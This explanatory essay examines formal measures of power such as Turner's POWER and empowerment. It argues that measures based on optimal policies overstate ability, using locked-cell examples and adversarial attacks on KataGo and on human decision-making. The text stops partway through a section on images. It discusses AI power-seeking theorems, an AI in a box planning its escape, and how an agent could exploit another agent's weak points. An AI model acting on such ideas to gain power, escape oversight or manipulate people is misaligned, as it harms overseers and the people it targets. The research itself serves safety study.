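# Why measures based on optimal policies overstate what an agent can do

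## Measuring ability by the best possible policy

In decision theory and artificial intelligence, an agent is anything that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal, such as a person, an animal or a chess program. Several formal measures of an agent's power are based on how well the best possible strategy would do from the agent's current situation. This can greatly overstate the agent's ability. For example, a prisoner whose cell has a keypad lock counts as able to leave even if she has no idea of the code, because some sequence of key presses opens the door.

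Much of the interest in these measures comes from AI safety. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, want to measure power so that people can recognise when an AI system is amassing it and when they are losing their own. The same mathematics applies to machines and to people, such as prisoners.

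### A small decision problem

The usual setting is a Markov decision process, or MDP. It has a set of states, a set of actions, and a transition function, which gives the probability of each possible next state based only on the current state and action. *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, a plain-language post by the AI researcher Alexander Matt Turner, explains this with the video game Pac-Man. The state is the game screen, and the screen and the player's next move determine what can happen next.

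A much smaller example, adapted from the same post, has five states:

```
start ──> candy
  │
  └────> wait ──> chocolate
           │
           └────> hug
```

At the start, the agent either eats the candy or waits. After waiting, it chooses between a chocolate bar and hugging a friend. Candy, chocolate and hug are final states, so the agent stays in whichever one it reaches.

A policy specifies what the agent does in every state it may meet. In this graph, the agent has two options in each of two states and no choice elsewhere, so there are four policies. Under two of them, the agent eats the candy immediately, and these two differ only in what it would have done after waiting.

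A reward function represents the agent's goal by assigning a number to each state. A discount rate γ between 0 and 1 sets how much future rewards count. A reward one step ahead has weight γ, a reward two steps ahead has weight γ², and so on. At γ = 0.5, a reward one step ahead counts half as much as the same reward now. The value of a policy is the expected sum of these weighted rewards, and the optimal value of a state is the highest value any policy achieves from that state.

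Suppose the rewards are 0 for start, 0.6 for candy, 0.1 for wait, 0.9 for chocolate and 0.3 for hug. At γ = 0.5, eating the candy is worth 0.6 and waiting for the chocolate is worth 0.5, so the optimal value of start is 0.6. At γ = 0.9, the candy is worth 5.4 and the chocolate 7.38, so the more patient agent should wait, and the optimal value of start is 7.38. These values depend on the graph, the rewards and the discount rate, but not on whether the agent is clever enough to pick the right branch.

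### From one goal to many

Optimal value measures success at a single goal. Power, as people ordinarily use the word, is broader. Philosophers have a "dispositional" account on which it is the ability to bring about a range of outcomes, and Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, took that account as their starting point. Money gives power because it helps with very many projects, and a person in physical restraints has little power because hardly any project can go forward. Whether the person happens to want chocolate or a hug should not matter much. So Turner and colleagues average the optimal value over many possible goals, as if behind a veil of ignorance about which one the agent will have. They write the result in capitals to keep it apart from the everyday notion:

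$$\text{POWER}_{\mathcal D}(s,\gamma)=\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{R\sim\mathcal D}\big[V^*_R(s,\gamma)-R(s)\big]$$

Here $s$ is the state whose POWER we want, and $R$ is a reward function representing one goal. $V^*_R(s,\gamma)$ is the optimal value of $s$ for that goal. The formula subtracts $R(s)$, the reward for the agent's current state, because the agent has no control over being there. $\mathbb{E}_{R\sim\mathcal D}$ is the average over reward functions drawn from the probability distribution $\mathcal D$.

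The fraction in front, (1−γ)/γ, keeps the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. Later rewards have weights γ, γ², γ³ and so on, which add up to γ/(1−γ), so multiplying by the fraction makes the weights add up to 1. POWER is therefore a weighted average of reward per time step, and it lies between 0 and 1 if all rewards do.

POWER takes the maximum over policies for each goal and then averages over goals, so the agent gets a separate best policy for every goal it might have. When rewards are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, a single policy used for all goals would average exactly 1/2 in every state of every graph. Any POWER above 1/2 with these rewards therefore comes from choosing the best policy separately for each goal.

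Turner and colleagues use this case of independent uniform rewards as their main illustration. In the candy state the agent has no choices left, and POWER is 1/2. After waiting it can take the better of two final states, and the expected maximum of two uniform draws is 2/3. At the start the answer depends on patience, because the POWER there is the average of

$$\max\big\{r_{\text{candy}},\;(1-\gamma)\,r_{\text{wait}}+\gamma\max(r_{\text{chocolate}},r_{\text{hug}})\big\}.$$

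When γ is close to 0, the agent in effect picks the better of two randomly drawn rewards, one for candy and one for waiting, so POWER is close to 2/3. As γ approaches 1, the weight on the reward for the one step spent waiting approaches 0. The agent gets the best of three final states, and POWER approaches 3/4.

If an agent can reach any of k final states with certainty, and their rewards are drawn independently and uniformly from 0 to 1, the expected value of the largest reward is k/(k+1). The chance that all k rewards fall below x is x^k, so this expected value is the integral of 1 − x^k from 0 to 1, which is 1 − 1/(k+1). It is 1/2 for one option, 3/4 for three and 0.9 for nine, and each further option adds less than the one before.

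Being able to visit a state without staying there adds only part of the POWER that full access would. Turner and colleagues give an example in which the agent can stay where it is or move to a neighbouring state, from which it must return immediately. As γ approaches 1, its POWER tends to 7/12. This is between the 1/2 of an agent with no choice and the 2/3 of an agent free to settle in either state, because this agent can spend at most every other step in the neighbouring state.

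"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" proves that if an agent can move between two states in a single step, in both directions and with certainty, the POWER of the two differs by at most (1−γ) times the range of possible rewards. If the agent is very patient (γ close to 1), a state one reversible step away from a high-POWER state therefore has almost as much POWER.

### Attainable utility

An agent's attainable utility for a goal is how well it could achieve that goal from a given state. For an agent that cares only about chocolate, eating the candy reduces attainable utility to zero. POWER is the average of attainable utilities over goals, after the adjustments in the formula, where "could achieve" means "would achieve under the best policy".

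The idea had a practical use before Turner and colleagues defined POWER. On the podcast AXRP, Turner described a method from *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, an earlier paper he wrote with Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Prasad Tadepalli. The method discourages an agent from doing damage while pursuing its goal. The designers give the agent a task and a handful of randomly generated reward functions. For each of these functions, the method compares how well the agent could do after a proposed action with how well it could do after doing nothing. It then averages the absolute differences and subtracts the average from the agent's reward. In one test, the agent could shove a box irreversibly into a corner or take a slightly longer path around it, and the penalty counted against shoving the box.

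Turner said that when he wrote that paper, he had no formal explanation for why keeping the ability to pursue random goals should protect anything people care about. The informal explanation was that abilities tend to increase or decrease together. For example, a dead agent can do nothing, and a faster one can do more of almost everything. He wrote the POWER paper to find out what structure in an environment causes this.

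### The choice of goals

POWER is an average over goals, so it depends on the distribution of goals $\mathcal D$, and changing $\mathcal D$ can reverse which of two states ranks higher. If $\mathcal D$ contains only the goal of being in the candy state, then candy has a POWER of 1 and the wait state has 0, although waiting leaves more options open. Turner and colleagues make the same point about their own example, where a suitable distribution gives the highest POWER to a state the agent cannot leave.

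When Turner presented the idea in a short talk in June 2020, under his forum name TurnTrout, an audience member, habryka, objected that averaging is "not a free operation" and that power seemed to appear only under a very specific choice of measure. If goals were sampled from those that favour being unable to do anything, the agent would want only to shut itself off. Turner replied that in a system with finitely many states you can use the maximum-entropy distribution (the one that builds in the least information), or at least draw each state's reward independently from the same distribution. He said this gives a kind of neutrality and recovers the normal notion of power. He granted that the neutral distribution is unclear for utility functions in general, of which there are infinitely many.

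His answer works once someone has fixed the list of states, but that list is a choice. Replacing the single chocolate state with ten states, one for each of ten brands, raises the POWER of waiting from 2/3 to 11/12 for a patient agent, though few people would say the agent had become that much more powerful. A similar case came up in the AXRP interview, when the host, Daniel Filan, asked what happens in Pac-Man if every game ends on the same "game over" screen. Turner agreed that an agent concerned only with its long-run average reward would then have no general reason to stay alive, but would have one if the final screen also showed the board or the score.

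The final version of the POWER paper relies less on a neutral distribution. Turner and colleagues take any distribution of goals and form every other distribution that results from swapping which state gets which reward. If the options at one state include a copy of the options at another, at least as many of these distributions give the first state more POWER as give it less. They add that this counts every rearrangement equally, though some may be more likely than others in practice. The comparison also requires one state's options to contain a copy of the other's, which may not be true of two arbitrary states. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, uses a more abstract framework and also concludes that an agent's options cannot always be ranked by power.

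### Empowerment

Another measure, empowerment, leaves goals out altogether. Klyubin and co-authors introduced it in 2005, and Salge, Glackin and Polani survey it in *Empowerment* (2013). It is the amount of influence that an agent's actions could have on what it later perceives:

$$\mathfrak{E}=\max_{p(a)} I(A;S')$$

$A$ is the agent's action or sequence of actions, and $S'$ is the later state as the agent's sensors register it. The mutual information $I(A;S')$ is how much, on average, learning the action reduces uncertainty about the later state, measured in bits (one bit is the information in a fair coin toss). It is zero if the outcome is the same whatever the agent does. The formula takes the maximum across all probability distributions $p(a)$ over the actions. Information theorists call this maximum the capacity of the channel from the agent's actions to its sensors.

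When each action has one certain outcome, empowerment equals the logarithm of the number of distinguishable states the agent can reach. This makes it easy to compare with POWER in the candy example, where we compute empowerment over two steps.

| State | Final states within reach | POWER as γ approaches 1 | Two-step empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| start | 3 | 3/4 | 1.58 bits |
| wait | 2 | 2/3 | 1 bit |
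| candy | 1 | 1/2 | 0 bits |

The two measures give the same order here but diverge as the number of final states grows. Going from a thousand final states to two thousand adds one bit of empowerment but only about 0.0005 of POWER. The measures can also rank situations differently. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues construct environments where empowerment is highest for an interface with enormous influence over things that are irrelevant to all of the person's possible goals.

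Both measures contain a maximum over everything the agent might do. Suppose three agents start at the beginning of the candy graph. The first always eats the candy, so the mutual information between its actions and the final state is zero. The second tosses a fair coin at each choice and reaches the three final states with probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, so its mutual information is 1.5 bits. The third reaches each state with probability 1/3, for 1.58 bits. All three have an empowerment of 1.58 bits, because empowerment is calculated from the most informative way they could act rather than how they actually act.

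Empowerment researchers acknowledge this. Salge and colleagues say that the maximum assumes a controller that is "free to act", and that empowerment measures potential influence, which the agent may never exercise. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues use a broader version, in which each action may depend on everything that has happened so far, and they describe the maximising policy as a device for scoring the state, not a model of what the human will do. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) takes the same maximum over what it calls a "probing policy", and lets the modeller choose which parts of the future state count.

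Salge and colleagues distinguish an agent that knows the state of the world from one that does not, and the second never has more empowerment than the first. Suppose a lamp has a two-way switch that is equally likely to be wired either way round. Someone who knows the wiring has one bit of empowerment over the lamp, while someone who doesn't has zero, because "up" and "down" are each as likely to produce light as darkness. Even the measure for an agent without this knowledge assumes that the agent makes the best use of what it does know.

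### Why theorists chose the optimum

Measuring ability by the best possible policy doesn't require a model of the agent's mind. To say how well a real agent would do at a thousand different goals, we would have to know how it would act if it had each one, and we can't know this for people or for AI systems that nobody has built yet. Calculating the optimal value requires only the states, the actions and the transition probabilities. *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (2012) makes the same case for its own measure, arguing that the theory specifies the agent's body and surroundings but no controller, so it has no default distribution of actions to use.

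Treating all actions as equally likely would be a poor default. Suppose 99 of an agent's 100 actions lead to one outcome and the last leads to another. With equal probabilities, the mutual information is about 0.08 bits, as if the agent had almost no influence. The maximum is one bit, because an agent that wants the rare outcome can take the action that leads to it, provided it knows which action that is.

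Assuming optimal policies also makes proofs possible. For each policy, one can list how often it visits each state, with later visits discounted. This list depends only on the environment, and the policy's value is the sum of each visit count times the reward in that state. The optimal value is the largest such sum over all policies. To compare the POWER of two states, one can therefore compare the sets of lists available from each and look for symmetries between them. The theorems that optimal policies tend to seek power come from such comparisons. If the agent makes mistakes, comparing the sets is not enough, because one also has to know which list the agent will end up with.

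Turner and colleagues considered optimal policies a reasonable stand-in for highly intelligent agents, but conceded that even superhuman learned policies are rarely optimal. An appendix to their paper relaxes the assumption of optimality. On AXRP, Turner called optimality "pretty unrealistic in real world settings". The optimal value is still an upper limit on what any agent can achieve. If no policy gets the prisoner out of her cell, she cannot get out, however clever she is. But even if some policy would get her out, she might not be able to find it.

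## Why this measure counts strategies nobody could find

Turner pointed out this problem himself. In his talk as TurnTrout, he asked his audience to imagine a dozen soldiers about to shoot them. Anyone in that position seems to have almost no power, but their average optimal value, which POWER adjusts and rescales, is probably still high. Turner reasoned that the soldiers' brains are "not secure systems", so some strange series of twitches would probably incapacitate everyone looking. He called this an adversarial input, meaning an input chosen to make another decision-maker fail. For almost any goal, the optimal policy would start with the twitches and then pursue the goal.

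Nobody knows what the twitches are, and the person facing the soldiers has only a few seconds to find out. Turner wanted to be able to say that this person's power really is low. Otherwise, he said, we would have to admit that what people have in mind when they feel powerful is wholly subjective.

Whether people really have such weak points is a separate question. The objection to POWER requires only that a winning strategy exists and that the agent has no way of finding it. It can be set out as an argument:

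1. For each goal, POWER depends on the best of all possible policies.
2. These include policies that the agent could hit on only by luck.
3. Being able to do something takes more than the existence of a lucky guess that would do it.
4. Therefore, POWER can overstate what an agent is able to do.

### The locked cell

A prisoner in a cell shows how large the overstatement can be. Suppose there are ten final states, one in the cell and nine outside it. As in the candy example, the rewards are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. The agent is very patient, so only her final state matters. A free person can reach all ten states, including the cell, so her POWER is 10/11, or about 0.91. A prisoner behind a welded door can reach only the cell, so her POWER is 1/2.

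In the keypad version, a fixed six-digit code opens the door. The prisoner knows nothing about the code and has one attempt. If she gets it wrong, the keypad switches off and she stays in the cell forever.

For each of the million possible codes, she has policies that begin by entering it. Some of these policies enter the right code and then go to whichever of the nine places has the highest reward. If the cell has the highest reward, she can stay. All ten final states are therefore reachable by some policy, and her POWER is 10/11, the same as a free person's. Entering a code takes six steps, but this makes little difference because at γ = 0.999 those steps carry only 0.6% of the total weight.

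In practice, she can only guess. Her chance of success is p = 1/1,000,000, so on average she gets

$$(1-p)\cdot\tfrac{1}{2}+p\cdot\tfrac{10}{11}\approx 0.5000004.$$

In the guard version, a guard with a key replaces the keypad and watches the prisoner through a window. She can make ten different gestures and has time for six in a row, which again gives a million sequences. One of these makes the guard open the door. After any other, he walks away and never returns. The model describes the guard's responses as completely as it would describe a lock. Suppose the prisoner also has this description, as a wiring diagram of the guard's brain from which she could in principle calculate his response to any sequence. She can't do a million such calculations by hand before he leaves, so she guesses, and the numbers are the same as before.

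| Person | Final states some policy can reach | POWER | Average result in practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free person | 10 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Prisoner with a keypad | 10 | 0.91 | 0.50 |
| Prisoner with a guard | 10 | 0.91 | 0.50 |
| Prisoner behind a welded door | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The keypad prisoner is missing a fact that can't be worked out by thinking. The prisoner with the guard has all the facts but not enough time to work out what follows from them. A fast computer would get her out, but it wouldn't help the keypad prisoner.

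### Are the premises true?

Turner and colleagues define POWER using the best of all policies and set no condition on how an agent might come to choose one. Each goal gets its own best policy, so the lucky guesses can also differ from goal to goal. Suppose each of the nine places outside had its own door and its own six-digit code. The prisoner would need nine different lucky guesses for nine different goals, but her POWER would still be 10/11. Empowerment has the same flaw, since it is log₂ 10, or 3.32 bits, for both the free person and the keypad prisoner. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, note that it doesn't account for bounded rationality, meaning the limits on what people know and can work out.

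Whether the policies include one that happens to enter the right code depends on the model. We could model the keypad cell with just two actions, "wait" and "try a code", where trying a code opens the door with probability one in a million. In that model no policy does better than guessing, and the prisoner's POWER is 0.5000004. But the transition function would describe the prisoner's ignorance as well as the door, so we would need a different model of the same cell for somebody who knew the code. We would also have to work out in advance which strategies the prisoner could find, and one attraction of using the optimal policy was that it required no such knowledge of the agent.

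POWER also depends on whether the outcome is left to chance or already settled. Suppose the keypad picks a new code at random after the prisoner has typed hers. Every policy then has a one-in-a-million chance of matching it, and her POWER is 0.5000004. If the code was set last week, her POWER is 0.91. She can't tell the two keypads apart and should bet the same amount on either, so the difference of 0.41 doesn't reflect any difference in her prospects.

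The same distinction applies to a lottery example in an appendix to the POWER paper. Turner and colleagues observe that under some policy the reader chooses a winning ticket, though it seems wrong to say that the reader has the power to win with high probability. The example is a problem for POWER if the winning ticket is fixed before the sale, as with scratch cards. If the draw happens after the sale and is random in the model, no policy makes winning likely, so the reader's POWER is not inflated.

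The claim about ability is the most open to dispute, because the word "can" has more than one sense. In one sense, the prisoner can open the door, because she is able to press any six keys in any order. In the same sense, anyone who can move the pieces can beat a chess champion if some sequence of moves would beat him. Someone might defend POWER as a measure of ability in this purely physical sense.

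This defence doesn't fit the purpose of the measure. Turner and colleagues wanted to capture the everyday notion of power, and their example of someone with little of it was a person in physical restraints. But some sequence of wriggles might get a person out of a pair of handcuffs, so if physical possibility were enough, the person in their example could turn out to have a lot of power. Physical possibility also can't explain why burglars want to know the codes to safes, since they are physically able to press the right keys whether or not they know the code.

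The limits of an agent's ability are harder to define. The prisoner might narrow down the code by noticing that four of the keys are worn, or by remembering that the governor uses birthdays as codes. At Turner's talk, audience member Ben Pace said he didn't have a good sense of how to define which solutions a human can and can't find, and that the same was true of AI systems. Turner agreed and said he had no clean answers yet. Here, a policy counts as accessible if the agent could find it and carry it out with its own knowledge, time and reasoning. Some policies will be borderline, but the objection needs only clear cases, such as entering the correct six-digit code when it was chosen at random.

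Even if all three premises are true, POWER doesn't overstate ability in every situation. An inaccessible policy makes no difference if an accessible one does just as well. For example, a secret passage behind the bookcase adds nothing to the POWER of someone who can reach the same places through an unlocked front door. In the candy example, anyone who sees the graph can find all four policies, so POWER is a fair measure there. The overstatement is the gap between what the best policy achieves and what the best accessible policy achieves, and it can be large when success depends on getting a long, arbitrary sequence exactly right.

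A model contains such sequences only if it is detailed enough. The Pac-Man player has a handful of moves, but a person has an enormous number of possible movements and utterances. A model that included all of them would include any movements that would get a prisoner past her guards, and the words that would persuade a stranger to hand over a fortune. Turner and colleagues prove that POWER can never exceed the expected value of the largest reward in the environment. If some sequence of movements led from almost anywhere to almost anywhere else, a very patient person's POWER would be close to this limit whatever her situation, so a prisoner would have almost the same POWER as a president.

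### Getting locked up and finding a way out

As a result, imprisoning someone may not lower her POWER. Suppose a person is free on Monday and someone locks her in the keypad cell on Tuesday. Her POWER is 0.91 on both days. A longer code would not change this, because the right code still exists and a patient enough agent loses almost nothing by pressing more keys. Her POWER would fall only if some of her options became impossible, or at least less likely, even under the best policy, as they would if someone welded the door shut.

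Turner suggested in his talk that it might be important to evaluate AI designs by how they respect human power. If evaluators measured that power by optimal value, they would record no loss when a system shut people in rooms with keypad locks.

The measure also fails to increase when an agent discovers a plan. Suppose the prisoner finds the code on a slip of paper under her mattress. What she can achieve on average rises from 0.50 to 0.91, perhaps the largest improvement that anything inside the cell could bring her, but her POWER was already 0.91 and does not change.

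Adding the slip of paper to the model makes no difference. If we included an action for looking under the mattress and a state in which the prisoner has read the code, the best policy from the original state would still enter the right code straight away. An optimal policy in an MDP is optimal for the true transition probabilities, so it never has to take a step to find out what they are. What the prisoner learns by looking for clues, asking a fellow prisoner or taking a course in lock-picking therefore can't add anything to POWER.

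After TurnTrout's talk, Rob Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, asked how to separate an agent's current power from its potential for future power. An agent in a box seems to have more power once it gets out, because it has new options. But if it can already think of a good plan for getting out, it seems to have that power while still in the box.

Turner called this "the big issue" with thinking about power in terms of optimal value. He said that an agent with consistent beliefs about the future will not expect to gain power. His reason was the conservation of expected evidence, a rule of probability under which you can't expect new evidence to move your beliefs in a particular direction. If you did, you should have changed your beliefs already. Suppose the prisoner thinks there is a 50% chance that the code is under her mattress. After looking, she will be able to achieve either 0.91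 or 0.50. If she takes into account that she can look, she should already estimate her ability at the average, about 0.70. The search will then raise or lower her estimate, but the average change she should expect is zero.

No action can noticeably raise a very patient agent's expected POWER. Whatever the agent could achieve after taking an action, it can already achieve by taking that action first, and the extra step barely reduces the value of the result. By this measure, a newborn with such patience has at least as much POWER as she can expect to have as an adult. A less patient agent can gain POWER, for instance by walking towards a junction, because the places beyond the junction are then fewer steps away.

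It still makes sense to say that an agent seeks power, because Turner and colleagues define power-seeking by comparison. One action is more power-seeking than another if it leads, on average, to states with more POWER. For a very patient agent, seeking power means choosing the action that loses the least POWER.

In Miles's story, the agent finds a reliable plan and then walks out. POWER reasonably counts little gain from walking out, because the agent already has the plan. A prisoner with the key in her pocket doesn't become much more powerful when she unlocks the door. The gain should come earlier, when she gets the key or thinks of the plan, but POWER leaves that gain out.

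Turner made a similar point in his answer to Miles. If getting out of the box is too hard for him, or he thinks it is, he would see himself as having a lot more power only after somebody let him out. That makes sense as a description of what a particular agent can find and do, but it isn't true of optimal value, which doesn't depend on whether a plan is too hard for the agent.

### When the ranking reverses

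In the locked-cell example, POWER misses a difference between two situations. It can also put two situations in the wrong order. In the appendix with the lottery ticket, Turner and colleagues describe an environment with five final states, which we can label A to E:

```
start ──> left ───> A   (half of the actions)
  │         └─────> B   (the other half)
  │
  └────> right ───> C   (one action)
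            ├─────> D   (one action)
            └─────> E   (all remaining actions)
```

The agent can choose from 10 to the power of 10¹⁰ actions, which is a 1 followed by ten billion zeros. It starts with no knowledge of the environment but can try actions in a simulator. At first it acts at random. It soon learns how to get to A, B and E, because a large share of the actions leads to each, but it will almost certainly never find C or D. If it had tried a trillion actions a second since the Big Bang, it would have made fewer than 10³⁰ attempts, a negligible fraction of the total.

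With uniform rewards and a very patient agent, POWER is 2/3 in the left state, which leads to two final states, and 3/4 in the right state, which leads to three. But an agent that hasn't found C or D always ends up in E if it goes right, and gets 1/2 on average. If it goes left, it can choose between A and B, and gets 2/3 on average. POWER therefore ranks the right state higher, even though this agent can do better from the left. Turner and colleagues accept that in one sense the left state gives the agent more power, and they then define a version of POWER based on the policy the agent would actually follow. Turner included the same discussion in his thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022).

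The reversal doesn't depend on the very large number of actions in this example. Suppose the prisoner can either stay in the keypad cell, with its ten final states, or move to a village she can never leave, with eight places to settle and all the doors open. The POWER of the cell is 0.91 and the POWER of the village is 8/9, or 0.89, so if she chose by POWER, she would stay in the cell. She would then have to guess the code, and would get 0.50 on average, compared with 0.89 in the village.

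## Weak points in other agents

In the guard version of the locked cell, the prisoner's POWER is high because of a quirk in another person's brain. An MDP has only one agent, so its transition function has to describe everyone else, including their quirks.

Suppose a second agent follows a fixed policy σ, where σ(b|s) is the probability that it takes action b in state s. Let T(s′|s,a,b) be the probability that the next state is s′ if the first agent does a and the second does b. For the first agent alone, the transition probabilities are

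$$P(s'\mid s,a)=\sum_b \sigma(b\mid s)\,T(s'\mid s,a,b).$$

If the second agent's behaviour depends on its memory or mood, the modeller adds those to the state. The optimal policy in this MDP is a best response, meaning the policy that does best against this particular σ. It exploits everything the second agent does, including its mistakes.

For example, suppose a player bets a pound a round at rock-paper-scissors against a computer that chooses its moves with a pseudo-random formula. The moves look random, but the formula and its starting number determine all of them in advance, so some list of replies wins every round. The optimal value is therefore a pound a round, while a player who doesn't know the formula can expect to break even.

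Researchers sometimes deliberately treat a game-playing program's replies as part of the environment, to find out how badly an opponent could beat the program. *GARIP* (2026) does this by freezing a trained program and training a new opponent to do as well as possible against it.

Other agents tend to make the overstatement larger because their reactions can depend on small details and have large consequences. Kicking a stone slightly differently only slightly changes where it lands, but a slightly different sentence to a bank manager might determine whether you get a loan. A detailed model of a person is likely to contain many more long, arbitrary sequences of actions with large effects than a detailed model of a stone.

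### Could a sight disable a brain?

How much this matters depends on whether real agents have such weak points. Readers of Turner's talk disagreed about his claim that some series of twitches would incapacitate a firing squad. One quoted the claim and wrote only "What?" Another replied that we already know about epilepsy, and that it would be surprising if there were no way to disable a given person's brain just by having them look at you. A third found this plausible but wasn't sure it was probable, and could imagine it happening if you could do "something like backprop through the human mind".

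Backpropagation, or backprop, calculates how small changes to a neural network's input or internal settings would change its output. Applied to a brain, it would show which small change in what a person sees would push the brain furthest towards a chosen reaction.

Epilepsy only partly supports the claim. Flashing lights cause seizures in some people, so a sight can incapacitate some brains. But most people don't react this way, a human body can't flash like a strobe light, and the twitches would have to work on a dozen different people before any of them fired. The remark about backprop raises a separate question about what someone would need to find such an input. Experiments on game-playing programs give some evidence about both the claim and this question.

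### An unnoticed weakness in KataGo

In the board game Go, two players take turns placing stones to surround territory and capture each other's stones. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time. KataGo uses a neural network to suggest moves and then searches possible continuations. Researchers measure this search in "visits" per move. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo with 4,096 visits is much stronger than the best human players.

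Researchers trained a second program, the adversary, to beat KataGo. The adversary started with a random network and played against frozen copies of KataGo, starting with early, weak versions and moving to stronger ones as it improved. It learned only from its own moves. When it planned ahead, it ran KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It could do this for any position but couldn't see the numbers inside the network. This is called gray-box access. It is less access than the backprop commenter had in mind, because backprop needs those numbers.

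The first adversary learned to get KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while KataGo was behind on points under the rules used for computer Go. It won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search, after training with 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo. The researchers then stopped KataGo from passing while a pass could still affect the result, and this adversary lost all 1,000 games in the next test.

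Repeating the training against the repaired program produced a different attack. The new adversary gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then surrounds the ring and captures it. In these games, KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% until shortly before the end, often until one move before the capture. The adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games against the original KataGo with 4,096 visits. It still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo used ten million visits, which takes over an hour per move on a high-end home computer. Training the adversary took about 14% as much computing power as training KataGo.

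Neither adversary is good at Go, and human amateurs beat both. The adversaries beat KataGo because they have learned to exploit its particular mistakes.

Suppose a weak club player plays this version of KataGo, with 4,096 visits, and wants only to win. The adversary can make only the moves she can, so its policy is one of the policies in her model. Her optimal value, measured as a probability of winning, is therefore at least about 97%, but her real chance is close to zero if she has never heard of the attack.

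KataGo came out in 2019, and many enthusiasts and professionals have used it to practise and analyse games. As far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited these weaknesses before they did. People have since used the ring attack against other leading programs, including ELF OpenGo, which its developers described in a 2019 paper. A way to beat a superhuman program had therefore existed for at least three years before anyone found it.

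Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, learned the attack by studying records of the adversary's games and could carry it out without a computer's help. Pelrine won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public Go server. Pelrine also won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, an advantage with which a human professional would almost never lose.

The policy was therefore inaccessible to Go players in 2021, but a good player who had read about it could use it a couple of years later. A team with enough computers could find it before any human player knew of it. Optimal value does not reflect these differences in access.

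The attack on KataGo was still much easier than stopping a firing squad would be. Wang and colleagues could practise on a copy of KataGo that never changed and start a new game after every loss, whereas someone facing a firing squad has no copy of the soldiers to practise on and gets one attempt. The adversary also only won a board game by legal moves, which is much less than making its opponent stop working.

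The adversary did much worse against programs it hadn't trained on, winning 6.1% of games against the Go program Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. Pelrine, who understood the idea behind the attack, adapted it and beat Leela Zero too. Soldiers' brains also differ, so an input that worked on a dozen of them might need to rely on a weakness they share.

### Attempts to repair it

Such weak points can be hard to remove, so the overstatement may not shrink as programs improve. In December 2022, KataGo's developers began to start 0.08% of its training games from positions where the ring attack was under way. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 50 games against a new version of KataGo, even when KataGo used only 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against that version, and it won 47% of games even when KataGo used 4,096 visits.

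*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean et al., 2024) tested this defence and two others. One consisted of nine rounds in which an adversary looked for a new attack and a version of KataGo then trained against it. The other replaced KataGo's convolutional neural network with a vision transformer. Convolutional networks combine information from small patches of the board, so they might have had trouble recognising a long ring.

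For each defence, they trained new adversaries against the finished program. The table gives results for ring attacks.

| Defence | Visits per move by the defended program | New adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Attack positions in training, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| Attack positions in training, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

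The defences did make attacks harder. *Beyond the Board*, a summary from the research institute FAR.AI, reports that the adversary that won 65% of games against the December 2023 version won only 27% when KataGo used 65,536 visits. After the nine rounds, Tseng and colleagues trained a fresh adversary with less than 5% of the defender's computing power. It won 81% of games when the defender used 512 visits, but only 4% at 4,096 visits.

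They also found a "gift attack", which doesn't involve rings. KataGo gives away two stones as if it could capture one back, but a rule against repeating earlier positions forbids the capture. The attack won 91% of games against the December 2023 version with 512 visits.

Tseng and colleagues conclude that defending against any fixed attack takes little effort compared with finding one. But a slightly different ring can defeat the program again, though people who understand the idea can easily handle every variation. They suspect the training method is responsible, because a program that only plays against itself may never explore the positions in which it is weak.

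*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reported better results from a network that alternates convolutional and transformer layers. In 720 games started from 24 openings that already contained a ring, the existing adversary beat an ordinary network 70% of the time and the new one 24% of the time. But that adversary had trained against KataGo. Earlier defences had also done well against old attacks and then failed against new ones, so the 24% could rise a lot if someone trained an adversary specifically against this network.

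Programs for games other than Go also have weak points. In Connect Four, the newly trained opponents in *GARIP* won 79% of games against a program that had learned by ordinary self-play. In another board game, their win rate fell from 52% to 28% as the program's training went on, so programs seem much less exploitable in some games than in others.

### Experiments on people

An experimenter can't play thousands of games against a frozen copy of a person, but can build a model of how people behave and practise against that. In *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making* (2020), Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan used recurrent neural networks, which keep a running memory of what has happened so far, to model how people learn and choose. They then used these models to create artificial opponents that steer people towards a chosen pattern of behaviour.

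Dezfouli and colleagues tested the attack on three tasks and report that it succeeded in all of them. The first was a "bandit" task, in which people repeatedly choose between options that may or may not give a reward. The software fetched the reward information from a server before each choice, so the opponent could adjust the rewards to what the person had done so far. The second task required people to hold back a response, and the third involved a social decision.

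This resembles the work on KataGo, since the attacker practises on a stand-in before facing the real target. It also shows that people's choices have patterns that a machine can find and use. But the opponent in the bandit task controlled the rewards and influenced which button people tended to press. A person facing soldiers controls only her own movements and needs to stop the soldiers altogether.

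Experiments with images are closer to the example of the soldiers in one way, because the effect comes from what people see. Researchers can alter a photograph's pixels so slightly that people hardly notice, but a neural network changes its answer from "elephant" to "clock". In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) asked whether changes designed to fool networks also affect people.

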